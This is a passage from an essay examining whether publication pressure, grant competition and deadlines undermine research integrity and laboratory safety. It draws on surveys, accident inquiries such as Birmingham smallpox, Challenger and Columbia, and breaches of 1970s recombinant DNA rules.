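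Fanelli and colleagues found that productive and highly cited scientists were less likely to have a paper retracted and more likely to correct one. They had reasoned that if pressure to publish drives misconduct, retractions should be more common among scientists who publish a lot in prominent journals. Retractions were also no more common in countries where publications determine careers or university funding. They were more common among scientists early in their careers and, in some of the analyses, in countries that pay cash for papers.

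Fanelli, Schleicher and colleagues (2022), in *Do individual and institutional predictors of misconduct vary by country?*, studied another sign of possible misconduct: images that appeared twice when they shouldn't have. The study compared 293 *PLoS ONE* papers in which specialists had found such duplications with 586 papers without them, matched by the first author's country. Scientists in China and South Korea could earn cash for publications, and some Chinese institutions paid up to $165,000 for a paper in *Nature* or *Science*. In these two countries, duplications that looked deliberate were more likely if the first author was early in their career and published a lot. Elsewhere, productivity made no clear difference, and highly cited authors were less likely to have duplicated images.

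### Why the studies seem to disagree

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the surveys link publication pressure to questionable practices, while the studies of papers mostly concern fraud. The Dutch survey found no clear link between publication pressure and fraud either. A scientist who would never invent data may still leave out an awkward result or skip a control.

The studies also measure pressure differently. In the surveys, scientists report how much pressure they feel, while Fanelli and colleagues infer it from a scientist's output and country. A scientist with many papers may feel less pressure than a colleague with two papers and a contract about to expire. The higher risk early in careers fits this explanation, but it also fits inexperience, and the 2015 study found no sign that productivity mattered more for younger scientists.

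A paper is retracted only if somebody finds a problem with it. *Why Growing Retractions Are (Mostly) a Good Sign* concludes that the rise in retractions most plausibly reflects growing vigilance rather than more fraud. Prominent scientists could therefore have fewer retractions because they are more honest, work at better-run universities or are better at avoiding detection.

Surveys have a different weakness because the same person reports both the pressure and the bad practice. Someone who has cut corners may exaggerate the pressure as an excuse. In interviews for *Time, Quality, and Integrity*, researchers across disciplines said time pressure harmed research integrity. A Dutch assistant professor thought people would be tempted to remove outliers or invent hypotheses after seeing the data. Such accounts are plausible, but they are opinions about causes. According to the 2022 image study,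 feeling pressured may contribute to individual cases of fraud, even though the study found no general pattern.

Pressure to publish probably leads to somewhat more questionable research, but its effect on fraud is uncertain except in countries that offer cash rewards for publishing. Neither finding shows the effect of races specifically, because scientists can feel this pressure without having a rival.

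### Competition for grants

Grant panels reward a plan and a record of past work, often before anyone has the result. This could distort research differently than a race does.

Meirmans (2024), in *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, set out to test whether competition for grants increases questionable practices. In pilot interviews, scientists saw little direct connection but had many other complaints, so Meirmans switched to an open question about the good and bad effects of competitive funding on science. She asked 57 researchers in the Netherlands, where 20–30% of grant applications succeeded, and Switzerland, where 50–60% did. They typed their answers anonymously before discussing them.

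Of the 317 comments analysed, 262 were about the kind of science that gets funded. Some researchers said applying for grants makes people think their projects through. But researchers in both countries complained that competition favours predictable, fashionable work and exaggerated promises. A junior medical scientist in Switzerland said competition encourages small steps instead of something completely different.

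Kitcher's prize-seeking chemists spread out to avoid a crowded method, but grants can draw scientists to the same topic. One scientist in Anderson and colleagues' groups said everybody now studied prostate cancer because that was where the money was, and that five years earlier it had been breast cancer. If grants have this effect, they may also create more priority races.

Grant competition can reward concealment too. Several associate professors in those groups said they routinely applied for money to do work they had largely finished, because reviewers wanted evidence that it would succeed. *Grant writing and grant peer review as questionable research practices* calls this dishonest and argues that the system encourages it. It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. Conix, De Peuter and colleagues (2023) surveyed applicants and reviewers at the main research funder in Flanders for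 *Questionable research practices in competitive grant funding*, and noted that hardly anyone had studied questionable practices in funding.

The grant system may therefore make scientists more cautious about asking questions that could lead to a failed project. But a scientist who chooses a safe, fashionable topic may still be careless with a dangerous chemical.

### Laboratory safety

There is much less evidence about safety. None of Anderson and colleagues' six themes concerns accidents or precautions, and the Dutch survey covered the quality and honesty of research. On the two questions closest to safety, about 15% of respondents said they often supervised junior colleagues too little, and about 15% said they often paid too little attention to equipment, skills or expertise. Either failing could make a laboratory more dangerous, but the survey had no questions about whether anyone was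 at risk. Its main analysis also linked publication pressure to questionable practices as a group, not to these two.

In the best-known survey of laboratory safety, from 2012, the journal *Nature* and the University of California's Center for Laboratory Safety questioned about 2,400 scientists. Although 86% considered their laboratory safe, nearly half had been injured in a laboratory. Scientists' sense of safety is therefore a poor guide to the danger. But these figures don't show how many of the injuries came from hurrying, or whether haste mattered more than poor training or weak supervision.

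Asking injured scientists for the cause would only partly solve this. Someone who blames a lack of time may have had a rival, a grant deadline or too many experiments to run, and better training might have prevented the accident anyway. A more useful survey would ask scientists which precautions they had recently skipped and, separately, whether they believed another team was close to the same result. It would also ask how seriously their principal investigator takes safety, which seemed to matter among the manufacturing workers in Probst's survey.

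## What accident investigations say about schedule pressure

Schedule pressure is pressure to meet a date or a rate of output, whether or not a rival is involved. Accident reports are a good place to look for it because investigators can question the people involved, examine the equipment and read whatever records exist. After three well-known accidents at American universities, investigators mainly blamed poor safety management. The inquiries into the loss of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia describe schedule pressure at length. Investigators of the 1978 escape of smallpox virus from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, found signs of haste but did not list it as a cause.

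### How investigators get from an event to its causes

An investigator first works out what physically happened, such as which chemical caught fire and what lit it. The investigator then asks which precautions would have prevented the injury and why each was missing. The reasons usually have more to do with supervisors, managers, funders and regulators than with the injured person. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, a case study of a 2010 accident, explains this with the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. Each layer of protection has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

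Schedule pressure is hard for accident investigators to detect. They can check whether a shield was missing or whether a written safety procedure existed. But pressure is a reason for a choice, and people rarely write down that they skipped a step to save time. Witnesses may also have a motive to distort their accounts. An injured worker may blame a demanding boss, and a boss who fears prosecution may deny having hurried anyone.

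Hindsight can make schedule pressure look more important than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events. Those who were told the outcome judged it to have been more likely than those who were not. An email about a deadline looks ominous after an explosion, but many laboratories that never had an accident have similar emails.

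To show that deadlines contribute to accidents, an investigator would need to know how common deadlines are in laboratories where nothing went wrong, or how the same team worked when it had more time. Accident reports seldom contain either comparison. If 80% of laboratories were working to a deadline at any given time, about 80% of accidents would happen in laboratories with a deadline even if deadlines had no effect on safety. American universities also lack a full count of accidents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board had gathered preliminary information on 120 laboratory incidents since 2001, but found no national system for reporting them.

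### The explosion at Texas Tech

On 7 January 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University was stirring an explosive compound in a mortar when it detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye.

He was working on an explosives-detection project funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. He and a first-year student had been making a compound derived from nickel hydrazine perchlorate in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. They needed enough for several tests and worried that separate batches would differ, so they decided to make a single batch of about 10 grams. The two principal investigators had set a limit of 100 milligrams, but they had told only some of the students, and only verbally. None of the students interviewed afterwards knew of a strict limit. The pair did not consult the principal investigators before making the larger batch, and no written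 rule required them to.

The students had found that small amounts did not explode on impact when wet with water or hexane, a solvent, and assumed the same was true of a large amount. The senior student added hexane to about half the batch and gently broke up the clumps with a pestle. He took off his goggles and walked away, then came back to stir the mixture once more without putting them back on.

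The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot punish anyone, found failures at every level. Nobody had formally assessed the danger of the compound. The university had modelled its safety plan on a federal standard concerned mainly with toxic chemicals, not explosive ones. Its safety inspectors had no power to close a laboratory and reported to the vice president for administration and finance, who had no authority over research. Homeland Security had set no safety conditions specific to work with explosives. About three years earlier, the research groups had also missed a warning when a student confused two units of measurement and made 30 grams of an explosive. The student who was later injured saw a principal investigator divide it into safer portions, but nobody reported the incident outside the groups.

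The Board's account contains nothing about a rival team, a deadline or pressure to publish. Some principal investigators did feel that safety inspections inhibited their research, but that is a complaint about interference. The large batch may have saved time, since the students would have needed 100 batches at the 100-milligram limit to make as much. But the students said they wanted enough material for the tests and consistent results, so concern for the quality of the research helped to make it more dangerous.

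The report doesn't mention competition, but that doesn't prove there was none. The investigators relied mainly on interviews because the laboratory notebooks lacked dates and sometimes omitted the amounts of chemicals used. They do not say whether they asked about rivals or deadlines. If the students hoped to save time, they failed, because Texas Tech stopped its work on explosives for about four months after the accident and partner universities stopped theirs for up to ten.

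### The UCLA fire and the Hawaii explosion

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was drawing tert-butyllithium, a liquid that ignites in air, into a plastic syringe when the plunger came out. She was not wearing a laboratory coat. Her clothes caught fire, and she died 18 days later. California's workplace safety agency fined the university for inadequate training, missing protective clothing and failing to correct hazards that an inspection had identified two months earlier, but it cited no violation concerning a deadline or a rival.

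Sangji was making roughly three times as much as in an earlier run of the same reaction. The Texas Tech accident also happened when someone scaled up a dangerous procedure. Scaling up alone is not evidence of haste, because chemists routinely make more of a substance once a reaction works. Prosecutors later brought criminal charges against the university and the head of the laboratory, but both cases ended in agreements, so no trial examined why the work was done that way.

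Thea Ekins-Coward, a postdoctoral researcher, lost an arm in an explosion at the University of Hawaii at Mānoa on 16 March 2016. She was working with a tank of pressurised hydrogen and oxygen. According to UCLA's *Craig Merlic leads UCCLS safety investigation at University of Hawai’i (UH)*, the most likely cause was static electricity that passed through a digital pressure gauge into the tank. The explosion caused about $800,000 in damage.

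In *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion*, Merlic, Ngai and colleagues (2016) concluded that missing risk assessment, poor oversight and the lack of a safety culture contributed to the accident. Their summary of what went wrong does not include time pressure. The university had no formal procedure for assessing the risks of explosive gases. A safety inspector visited in January, when the storage tank was already in the laboratory, and noted only problems with paperwork. Ekins-Coward had asked her principal investigator, in written notes, whether a flame-resistant coat was advisable. Chemistry World's *University cited for 15 safety violations related to a blast* reported that Hawaii's workplace safety agency found 15 violations, with fines of up to $115,500.

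### The smallpox laboratory that was about to close

Birmingham is a better test because the laboratory had a closing date and investigators could reconstruct how its workload changed. Janet Parker, a medical photographer, worked on the floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham Medical School. Doctors diagnosed her with smallpox on 24 August 1978, ten months after the world's last known natural case. She died on 11 September. Her mother caught the disease from her and recovered. Parker had no part in the research, so her death was an external harm.

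The government asked the microbiologist R. A. Shooter to lead an investigation. His *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (1980) concluded that Parker had caught a strain the laboratory had received in May. The investigators could not interview Parker or Henry Bedson, the head of the laboratory, who died by suicide soon after the inquiry began.

Bedson's group was trying to improve ways to tell smallpox from related animal viruses, which the World Health Organization (WHO) considered important to its campaign to eradicate smallpox. But WHO also wanted fewer laboratories to keep the virus, and in September 1977 it declined to make Birmingham one of its permanent centres. Bedson himself then proposed ending the smallpox work at the end of 1978, and WHO agreed to that deadline.

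There is good evidence that the work sped up. A new method of identifying viruses by their proteins required more virus, and staff estimated that work with smallpox had tripled by March 1977. In May 1978 Bedson obtained 22 more strains. Shooter wrote that from then on the pace and scale of the work increased "perhaps by as much as tenfold", and that there seemed to be some urgency to finish by the end of the year. Staff had grown and harvested all the new strains by the end of July. Parker probably caught the virus in the last week of that month.

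Producing more virus made it harder to contain. Staff sometimes drew fluid from as many as 90 dishes in one session, working on an open bench because the safety cabinet was too small. They also used equipment in an adjoining room without first changing their gloves and gowns. The laboratory had not reconsidered its safety arrangements when it started producing large quantities. Shooter noted that the unsafe practices coincided with the increase in production and the urgency of the final summer.

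The closing date also weakened the case for better equipment. Before WHO inspected the laboratory in May 1978, Bedson wrote that meeting its standards would be slow and expensive, and was "quite unjustified" because the work was about to stop. The inspectors had considerable reservations about the laboratory, but WHO let it continue. Shooter thought the closing date and the importance of the research had influenced that decision. A deadline can therefore add risk even if nobody hurries, because people see little point in paying for precautions they won't need for long.

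Shooter blamed the laboratory's failure to follow its own safety rules and the failure of several organisations to notice. He did not list urgency as a cause, and the laboratory had other problems. Bedson was busy with teaching and administration, and a researcher who did much of the smallpox work said he had never supervised her handling of live virus. A trainee was allowed to work with smallpox nine months after joining. Shooter also thought the laboratory had probably infected another photographer in 1966, when it had no closing date and staff worked on an open bench without a safety cabinet.

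Some of the facts remain in dispute. Bedson told WHO in June 1978 that the scale and variety of the work had declined since 1973, but Shooter rejected this claim. A local committee that included Bedson met just after the diagnosis, and its notes record no change in the nature of the work for several months. Magistrates later dismissed a prosecution of the university. The university said it was in no way at fault and that much of Shooter's assessment was wrong.

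Nobody knows how the virus reached Parker. Shooter thought it had most probably travelled through a service duct to a room where she often used the telephone, or been carried on a person who had visited the laboratory. The microbiologist Mark Pallen argued in a 2018 book, based on court transcripts and interviews, that she had probably gone into one of the laboratory's rooms. If so, poor control over visitors mattered more than gaps around the duct, although larger quantities of virus would also have made a visit more dangerous.

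Later accounts can sound more certain than the investigators were. The Birmingham Post described Bedson as caught in "a race against time" and said Shooter's report had declared that the virus travelled up the duct. Shooter reported only an apparent sense of urgency and was not certain of the virus's route.

The laboratory was probably hurrying, and this probably made an escape more likely, but we can't tell whether another year would have saved Parker. Bedson wasn't trying to beat another team. The 22 strains came from the London laboratory that he expected to become the only one in Britain working on smallpox.

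### Challenger and a rate of flights

The shuttle inquiries provide the fullest official accounts of schedule pressure. They had far more documents and staff than a typical investigation of a university accident.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C) because cold could stop the O-rings from sealing properly. NASA managers objected, and one of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and NASA launched at 36°F (2°C). The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, concluded that Thiokol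 had changed its position to accommodate a major customer.

The chapter "Pressures on the System" in the Commission's 1986 report described how the flight schedule was straining the whole programme. NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned to fly 24 a year by 1990. Crews faced shorter training, and technicians took parts from one shuttle to get another ready. When flights followed each other quickly, NASA could not be sure of dealing with a serious problem from one before launching the next. O-ring damage was one such problem. It had appeared on earlier flights, and NASA had repeatedly waived a formal restriction on launching while it remained unsolved.

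The Commission blamed the country's reliance on the shuttle for "relentless pressure" on NASA to fly more often. But it did not conclude that NASA had gone ahead with this launch to meet a date. It questioned the main decision-makers under oath about rumours of outside pressure to launch and found no evidence of any. Mulloy said he had objected to Thiokol introducing a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch. NASA had already postponed the flight several times that month.

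In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had come to regard O-ring damage as acceptable after years of shuttle flights that returned safely with it. She called this process the normalisation of deviance, and she rejected the idea that managers had knowingly gambled with lives to stay on schedule. In her account, pressure to keep flying gradually changed what people considered normal. An investigator who looked only for someone choosing the schedule over safety on the night before the launch would miss that effect.

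### Columbia and a single date

Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, again killing seven people. During launch, insulating foam had struck its left wing and damaged the heat protection. Later that year, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board traced much of the schedule pressure to a single date.

NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a connecting section of the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004. The station had gone far over budget, and NASA's leaders saw the date as a test of whether the agency could keep its promises. Meeting it required 10 shuttle flights in less than 16 months. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the launch.

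The Columbia investigators described how schedule pressure affected the way managers handled foam strikes. In October 2002, foam came off during an earlier launch and hit a booster. Managers assigned someone to look into it but did not classify it as an anomaly, which would have called for a more formal resolution before later flights. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the damaged wing, but managers did not pursue the requests. The investigators concluded that managers worried mostly about how the foam strike might affect the schedule, not about the danger to Columbia.

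The Columbia Accident Investigation Board listed schedule pressure among the organisational causes of the 2003 shuttle accident, alongside tight budgets and the habit of treating an experimental vehicle as a routine one. It was more cautious about individual decisions. It wrote that the importance of the schedule "may have begun to influence managers' decisions" about the foam strike on an earlier flight in October 2002. Even with internal documents and interviews, the board could not say what managers would have decided without the deadline.

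### How a deadline differs from a rival

The Rogers Commission described pressure from a planned flight rate and commitments to customers, and Columbia's managers were trying to meet a date that NASA had set. Neither shuttle inquiry blamed a race, although NASA did compete with Europe's Ariane rocket for commercial satellites in the 1980s.

A team that is on course to meet a deadline can use its spare days for extra checks and still finish on time. In a priority race, a team doesn't know when its rival will finish, so any delay might lose it the race. In Hill and Stein's model, even the first extra month lowers the chance of winning. We therefore expect deadlines to cause haste mainly near the end of a project or once a team falls behind, and rivals to cause it throughout.

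A deadline also differs from a race because someone has the power to move it. NASA could have postponed the Node 2 launch, and WHO could have given the Birmingham laboratory more time or closed it sooner, but a scientist can't postpone a rival's paper. A scientist can sometimes escape a race by changing topic, though, while an engineer assigned to a launch can't easily choose another one.

Some of the behaviour in these cases could easily occur in a race. People may put off a known problem until after the next milestone, or decide that better equipment isn't worth buying for work that will soon end. But the inquiries don't show how often this happens when the pressure comes from a rival, or how much danger it adds.

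The inquiries that found the most schedule pressure also had the most resources to look for it. University laboratories may have less of it, or their investigators may have been less able to find it. All six cases are accidents, so they can't be used to estimate how many hurried projects ended safely.

| Case | Pressure alleged | Source of the pressure | Evidence | Weight the investigators gave it |
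|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA fire, 2008 | None in the safety agency's violations | – | The violations concerned training, clothing and uncorrected hazards | None in the violations |
| Texas Tech explosion, 2010 | None | – | Students said they wanted consistent results and enough material for tests | None |
| Hawaii explosion, 2016 | None in the summary of causes | – | The summary blames risk assessment, oversight and safety culture | None in the summary |
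| Birmingham smallpox release, 1978 | Urgency to finish experiments | A closing date that WHO and the laboratory had agreed | 22 new strains, a large rise in workload and letters about the closing date | Shooter described it but did not list it as a cause |
| Challenger, 1986 | Pressure to fly more often | NASA's planned flight rate and reliance on the shuttle | Schedules, training and parts shortages, sworn testimony | A major problem in the programme, but not named as the reason for this launch |
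| Columbia, 2003 | Pressure to meet one launch date | NASA's promise on the space station | Schedules, the countdown screensaver, the handling of foam strikes | One of several organisational causes, with an uncertain effect on individual decisions |

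## Rule-breaking in the early gene-splicing races, 1974 to 1980

A breach of safety rules, if somebody notices it, can reveal a risk that hurt nobody and so would not appear in an accident investigation. In the late 1970s, biologists were racing to isolate genes just as the US government was introducing safety rules for the work. Three alleged breaches of these rules left detailed records.

### The pause of 1974

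Recombinant DNA combines pieces of DNA from different sources. Biologists make it with restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at specific points. In 1972 researchers in San Francisco isolated EcoRI, a restriction enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends, so pieces cut with it readily join together. A biologist can use EcoRI to splice an animal gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. Biologists call this cloning the gene and call the plasmid a vector.

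Concern about safety began with an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned but never carried out. He intended to combine DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and then put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread harmful genes. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

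Donald Fredrickson, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) during the recombinant DNA controversy, recalled in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) that many molecular biologists at the time were careless with microbes. He said they handled viruses on open benches and often had little training in working with dangerous organisms. He thought they worried more about keeping their competitive edge, and that their laboratory technique often reflected this. This is a rare direct claim that competition made scientists less careful about safety, but it is one administrator's recollection, and poor training could explain the same habits.

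Fredrickson also describes how competition worked against a safety precaution. Andrew Lewis, a young NIH virologist, was reluctant to share some possibly hazardous hybrid viruses unless recipients agreed to handle them safely. In August 1971 James Watson, whose laboratory wanted samples, listed ways he could force Lewis to provide them. Lewis supplied them the next month and pressed his superiors to require such agreements from recipients, which NIH eventually did.

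In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would create plasmids that could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a cell. The following February, about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on terms for resuming the work. An NIH committee adopted their draft statement as interim rules on the day the meeting ended, and NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976.

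According to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for a federal bioethics commission, there were no known violations of the voluntary phase of the pause. People who want to pause other risky research often cite this record, but the pause was short and covered only some experiments, and many scientists shared the worry behind it. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a breach could have gone unnoticed.

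### The race for the insulin gene

The 1976 guidelines required two kinds of containment. Physical containment ranged from P1, which was close to ordinary laboratory practice, to P4, which needed a laboratory like those used for biological weapons research. Biological containment meant using vectors and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to spread. An NIH advisory committee reviewed each new vector, but scientists could not use it until the NIH director certified it.

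By January 1977, NIH had certified only two vectors for work with mammalian genes. Biologists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), preferred pBR322, a newer vector that Herbert Boyer's laboratory there had designed. It was easier to use, and its designers expected it to pass less readily from one bacterium to another.

Insulin was an obvious target. People with diabetes relied on animal insulin, which often caused allergic reactions, and bacteria carrying the right gene might make the human version. At UCSF, William Rutter, who chaired the biochemistry department, and Howard Goodman combined their laboratories' efforts. Their rivals included Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard and a partnership between Boyer, the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles and Genentech, a small company.

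These teams had different goals, and Stern (1995) warns in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* that calling their work a race hides this. Gilbert told Stern that insulin was just one application of his laboratory's broader research, while a start-up like Genentech could go bankrupt if its few projects failed. Still, Cook-Deegan describes intense competition to clone mammalian genes, with people working around the clock as they neared a result.

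Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral researcher in Goodman's laboratory, did the cloning. The table follows the UCSF work through 1977.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15–17 January | The NIH committee provisionally approves pBR322 but wants more safety data. Ullrich hears by telephone that it is approved and starts work |
| 4 February | At a laboratory meeting, Goodman's researchers learn that NIH has not certified pBR322 |
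| 1 March | An NIH official confirms this to Goodman at a conference in Utah |
| 2 March | Ullrich confirms that he has cloned the rat insulin gene |
| 19 March | Ullrich destroys the bacteria carrying the gene |
| 18 April | NIH certifies another vector, pMB9, and Ullrich then clones the gene again |
| 9 May | The team submits a paper to *Science*, saying it used pMB9 |
| 23 May | Rutter and Goodman announce the first cloning of a mammalian gene at a press conference, without mentioning the breach |
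| 7 July | NIH certifies pBR322 |
| 30 September | *Science* reports the breach |

The review process was far slower than the research. The advisory committee met four times a year, while by Cook-Deegan's account the laboratories competed day by day and hour by hour. Ullrich cloned the gene in about six weeks, but NIH took almost six months to certify pBR322 after provisionally approving it. A careful team could therefore lose a race while waiting for permission, even if following the rules didn't slow its laboratory work.

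### Confusion or haste

Ullrich said he had not known that approval and certification were different. The committee was meeting in Miami, and Boyer telephoned the news from there to a colleague, who telephoned Ullrich. Ullrich told Rutter, who agreed to the work without checking. Peter Seeburg, another postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, made the same mistake when he cloned the gene for rat growth hormone.

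The rules were also new, and NIH often announced even formal certifications by telephone. Its deputy director, DeWitt Stetten, called the office responsible "desperately understaffed". Rutter later testified that the UCSF scientists had been delaying their research until NIH cleared a better vector, which suggests they had at first intended to comply.

Cook-Deegan adds that Ullrich had been in the United States for only six months, which seems to be wrong. In the oral history *Molecular Biologist at UCSF and Genentech*, Ullrich (2006) said he left Germany in October 1975, about 15 months before the cloning began. He could still have misunderstood a new rule.

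Competition could have contributed to the confusion. Cook-Deegan says laboratories passed on such news by telephone partly because they were competing so intensely. A less hurried team might have waited for written confirmation.

UCSF's biosafety committee, which oversaw compliance with the guidelines, later reported that Goodman's laboratory made no new clones after 4 February but grew and examined the ones it had. Confusion does not explain this work, and the committee found "no satisfactory explanation" for it. Scientists close to a prize had an obvious reason to continue, but no document from February records that reason.

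Ullrich testified in 1995 that he learned of the problem after the Utah conference in March and did not recall learning of it in February, so the question remains open (*In re Recombinant DNA Technology Patent and Contract Litigation*, U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana, 1995). When a lawyer suggested that Rutter and Goodman had instructed him to keep working with the DNA, Ullrich objected to the word. He thought the decision probably came from a discussion among several people.

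### What the courts decided

The University of California had patented the work, and in 1990 it sued the drug company Eli Lilly for infringing two insulin patents. Lilly argued, among other things, that the university had misled the patent office about which vector its scientists had used.

In December 1995 the trial judge, S. Hugh Dillin, largely accepted this argument. He found that the breach before 4 February was not necessarily intentional, but that the scientists knowingly broke the guidelines afterwards. He also found that the DNA in their *Science* paper and patent application came from the forbidden experiments, although both documents said the team had used pMB9.

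The evidence included two registered letters that Rutter and Goodman had sent each other in late March 1977, after Ullrich had destroyed the bacteria. The letters recorded a decision to keep the purified DNA, on the grounds that any hypothetical danger did not lie in the DNA itself. At the trial, both men said they had destroyed the DNA, but Dillin did not believe them.

Gilbert, the former rival from Harvard, testified as an expert witness. He compared the laboratory records with the published paper and found that pieces of DNA started and stopped at the same points in both. Repeating the experiment with another vector should have produced some differences. Gilbert was hardly neutral, but Ullrich and one of the university's experts agreed that one of the matches was very unlikely to be a coincidence.

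Dillin also blamed commercial interests for the continued use of the material. Within days of learning that the gene had been cloned, Goodman contacted Lilly and Genentech. His notes mention "money for lab" and shares. After a call to Genentech on 15 March he wrote, "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." These contacts came after the cloning, so they may explain why the scientists kept the DNA, but they are not evidence of why Ullrich started early.

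Dillin ruled that the university could not enforce the patent because it had deceived the patent office. An appeal court reversed that part of his decision in July 1997. Lourie (1997) wrote in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* that the method worked with either vector, so neither naming the wrong one nor breaking the NIH guidelines affected whether the university deserved a patent. The university still lost on the claims it had brought under this patent, because the patent described the rat insulin DNA but not the human version, which it also claimed.

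The appeal did not clear the scientists of breaking the guidelines. Lourie wrote that pBR322 "appears to have been used" but did not decide what the scientists had known or why they had continued, so Dillin's findings on those points remain one judge's reading of the evidence.

The two courts also disagreed about whether the breach might have affected who came first. Dillin thought no one could know whether the university would have applied for a patent first if it had followed the rules. The appeal court dismissed the idea that the university might have lost its lead through a delay as "unfounded speculation". The lead did not last anyway. The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978) reported that Genentech's partnership had announced in September that it had made human insulin in bacteria. Gilbert said the UCSF group had not yet got its bacteria to read the insulin gene.

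### The forbidden vector was safer

In May 1977, researchers at the University of Washington produced the data that NIH had been waiting for. When used with weakened bacteria, pBR322 was among the safest options available. Ullrich repeated the work legally with pMB9, a vector that Cook-Deegan considers technically inferior and less safe. The repeat was therefore probably slightly riskier than the original work, which had broken the rules.

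Nobody had these data when Ullrich began in January. The designers' expectations were reasonable, but the committee had asked for evidence and the laboratory went ahead without it. The laboratory still accepted a risk, although the risk turned out to be very small. Fears about recombinant DNA in general also proved exaggerated. The UCSF case gives some evidence that competition can weaken respect for a safety rule, but no evidence that this put anyone in danger.

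The concealment was more worrying, because a team that hides a harmless breach could also hide a dangerous one. Rutter told Stetten about the problem in an informal telephone call, and they decided against a formal report. The chairman of UCSF's biosafety committee heard only rumours, from a technician, in May. Protecting a discovery may not have been the only motive. Congress was considering strict laws on gene splicing that spring, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of a breach might have led it to pass them.

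### Martin Cline's patients

Martin Cline, a blood specialist who headed a department at UCLA, put patients at risk. In May 1979 he and his colleagues asked the university's review board for permission to try gene therapy on people with inherited blood disorders. They planned to take cells from a patient, treat the cells with DNA containing a working gene, and return them to the patient.

Review was slow in this case too, taking 14 months. UCLA had one committee for research on patients and another for recombinant DNA, and at first each waited for the other. Cline then proposed cutting up the DNA before using it, so that it would no longer count as recombinant and only the patient committee would need to approve it. According to Cook-Deegan, this change avoided a bureaucratic obstacle but arguably made the treatment more dangerous and less likely to work.

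When the board asked for outside experts, Cline resisted because he wanted to keep his ideas secret from competitors. The board let him reject direct competitors as reviewers, but all four experts it consulted still judged the experiment premature. Competition can weaken safety review even when nobody is rushing, because the experts best qualified to spot a danger may also be competitors who could take the idea.

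Cline went abroad before UCLA's board had decided on his proposal. On 10 July 1980 he treated a 21-year-old woman in Israel, and the following week a 16-year-old girl in Italy. He irradiated part of each patient's bone marrow to make room for the treated cells, a step he had never tested in this form on animals. He had promised the Israeli hospital and both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he did. The board rejected his proposal the day after he finished treating the second patient.

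Cline denied doing the experiments when an NIH ethicist asked about them, but the *Los Angeles Times* exposed him in October. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years, he had to attach the investigators' report to certain funding applications. Both patients survived for more than a decade, with the help of other treatments. The Israeli patient had a heart crisis soon after the experiment, but her disease was much more likely to have caused it.

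Cline said he had acted in his patients' interests. Cook-Deegan doubts this because Cline misled the patients and had very little evidence that the treatment could help them. Reputation is a plausible motive, since the first person to succeed at gene therapy would have become famous. But Cook-Deegan identifies no rival who was about to treat a patient, so the case is better evidence of ambition and secrecy than of a race. Cline had also fought the review board for over a year, and frustration may have influenced him.

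Cline's most serious breach was endangering patients by giving them radiation and an untested treatment without telling them the truth. They had agreed to take part, but not in the experiment he performed. His use of recombinant DNA was a less serious breach. Uncut DNA was probably the better choice technically, just as pBR322 was the better vector.

### The accusation against Charles Thomas

Charles Thomas, a biologist at Harvard Medical School, seemed a likely rule-breaker. He had served on the NIH committee that wrote the guidelines, yet he called the dangers of recombinant DNA "imaginary". Soon after the UCSF story broke in 1977, an environmental group found that NIH had no formal agreement on file covering his experiments. The press reported this, and it became the subject of a Senate hearing.

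Harvard and NIH investigated and concluded that Thomas's laboratory had always followed the safety rules, and nobody who worked there said otherwise. The missing agreement resulted from bureaucratic confusion involving Thomas, Harvard and NIH. Thomas lost access to his recombinant DNA grants for five months during the investigations.

To get his laboratory approved sooner for more hazardous work, Thomas misled Harvard's biosafety committee into believing that the delay was holding up his NIH grants. But he did not start the work without permission. A scientist's impatience with safety rules, even when he expresses it openly, is therefore weak evidence that he has broken them.

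### How many breaches went unseen

Cook-Deegan knew of only two cases in which researchers had broken the guidelines, at UCSF and UCLA. He saw this as part of a remarkable success for the rules, which most scientists respected. He may be right, but two known cases would be alarming among 20 competing laboratories and reassuring among 2,000, and nobody counted how many laboratories were tempted to break the rules.

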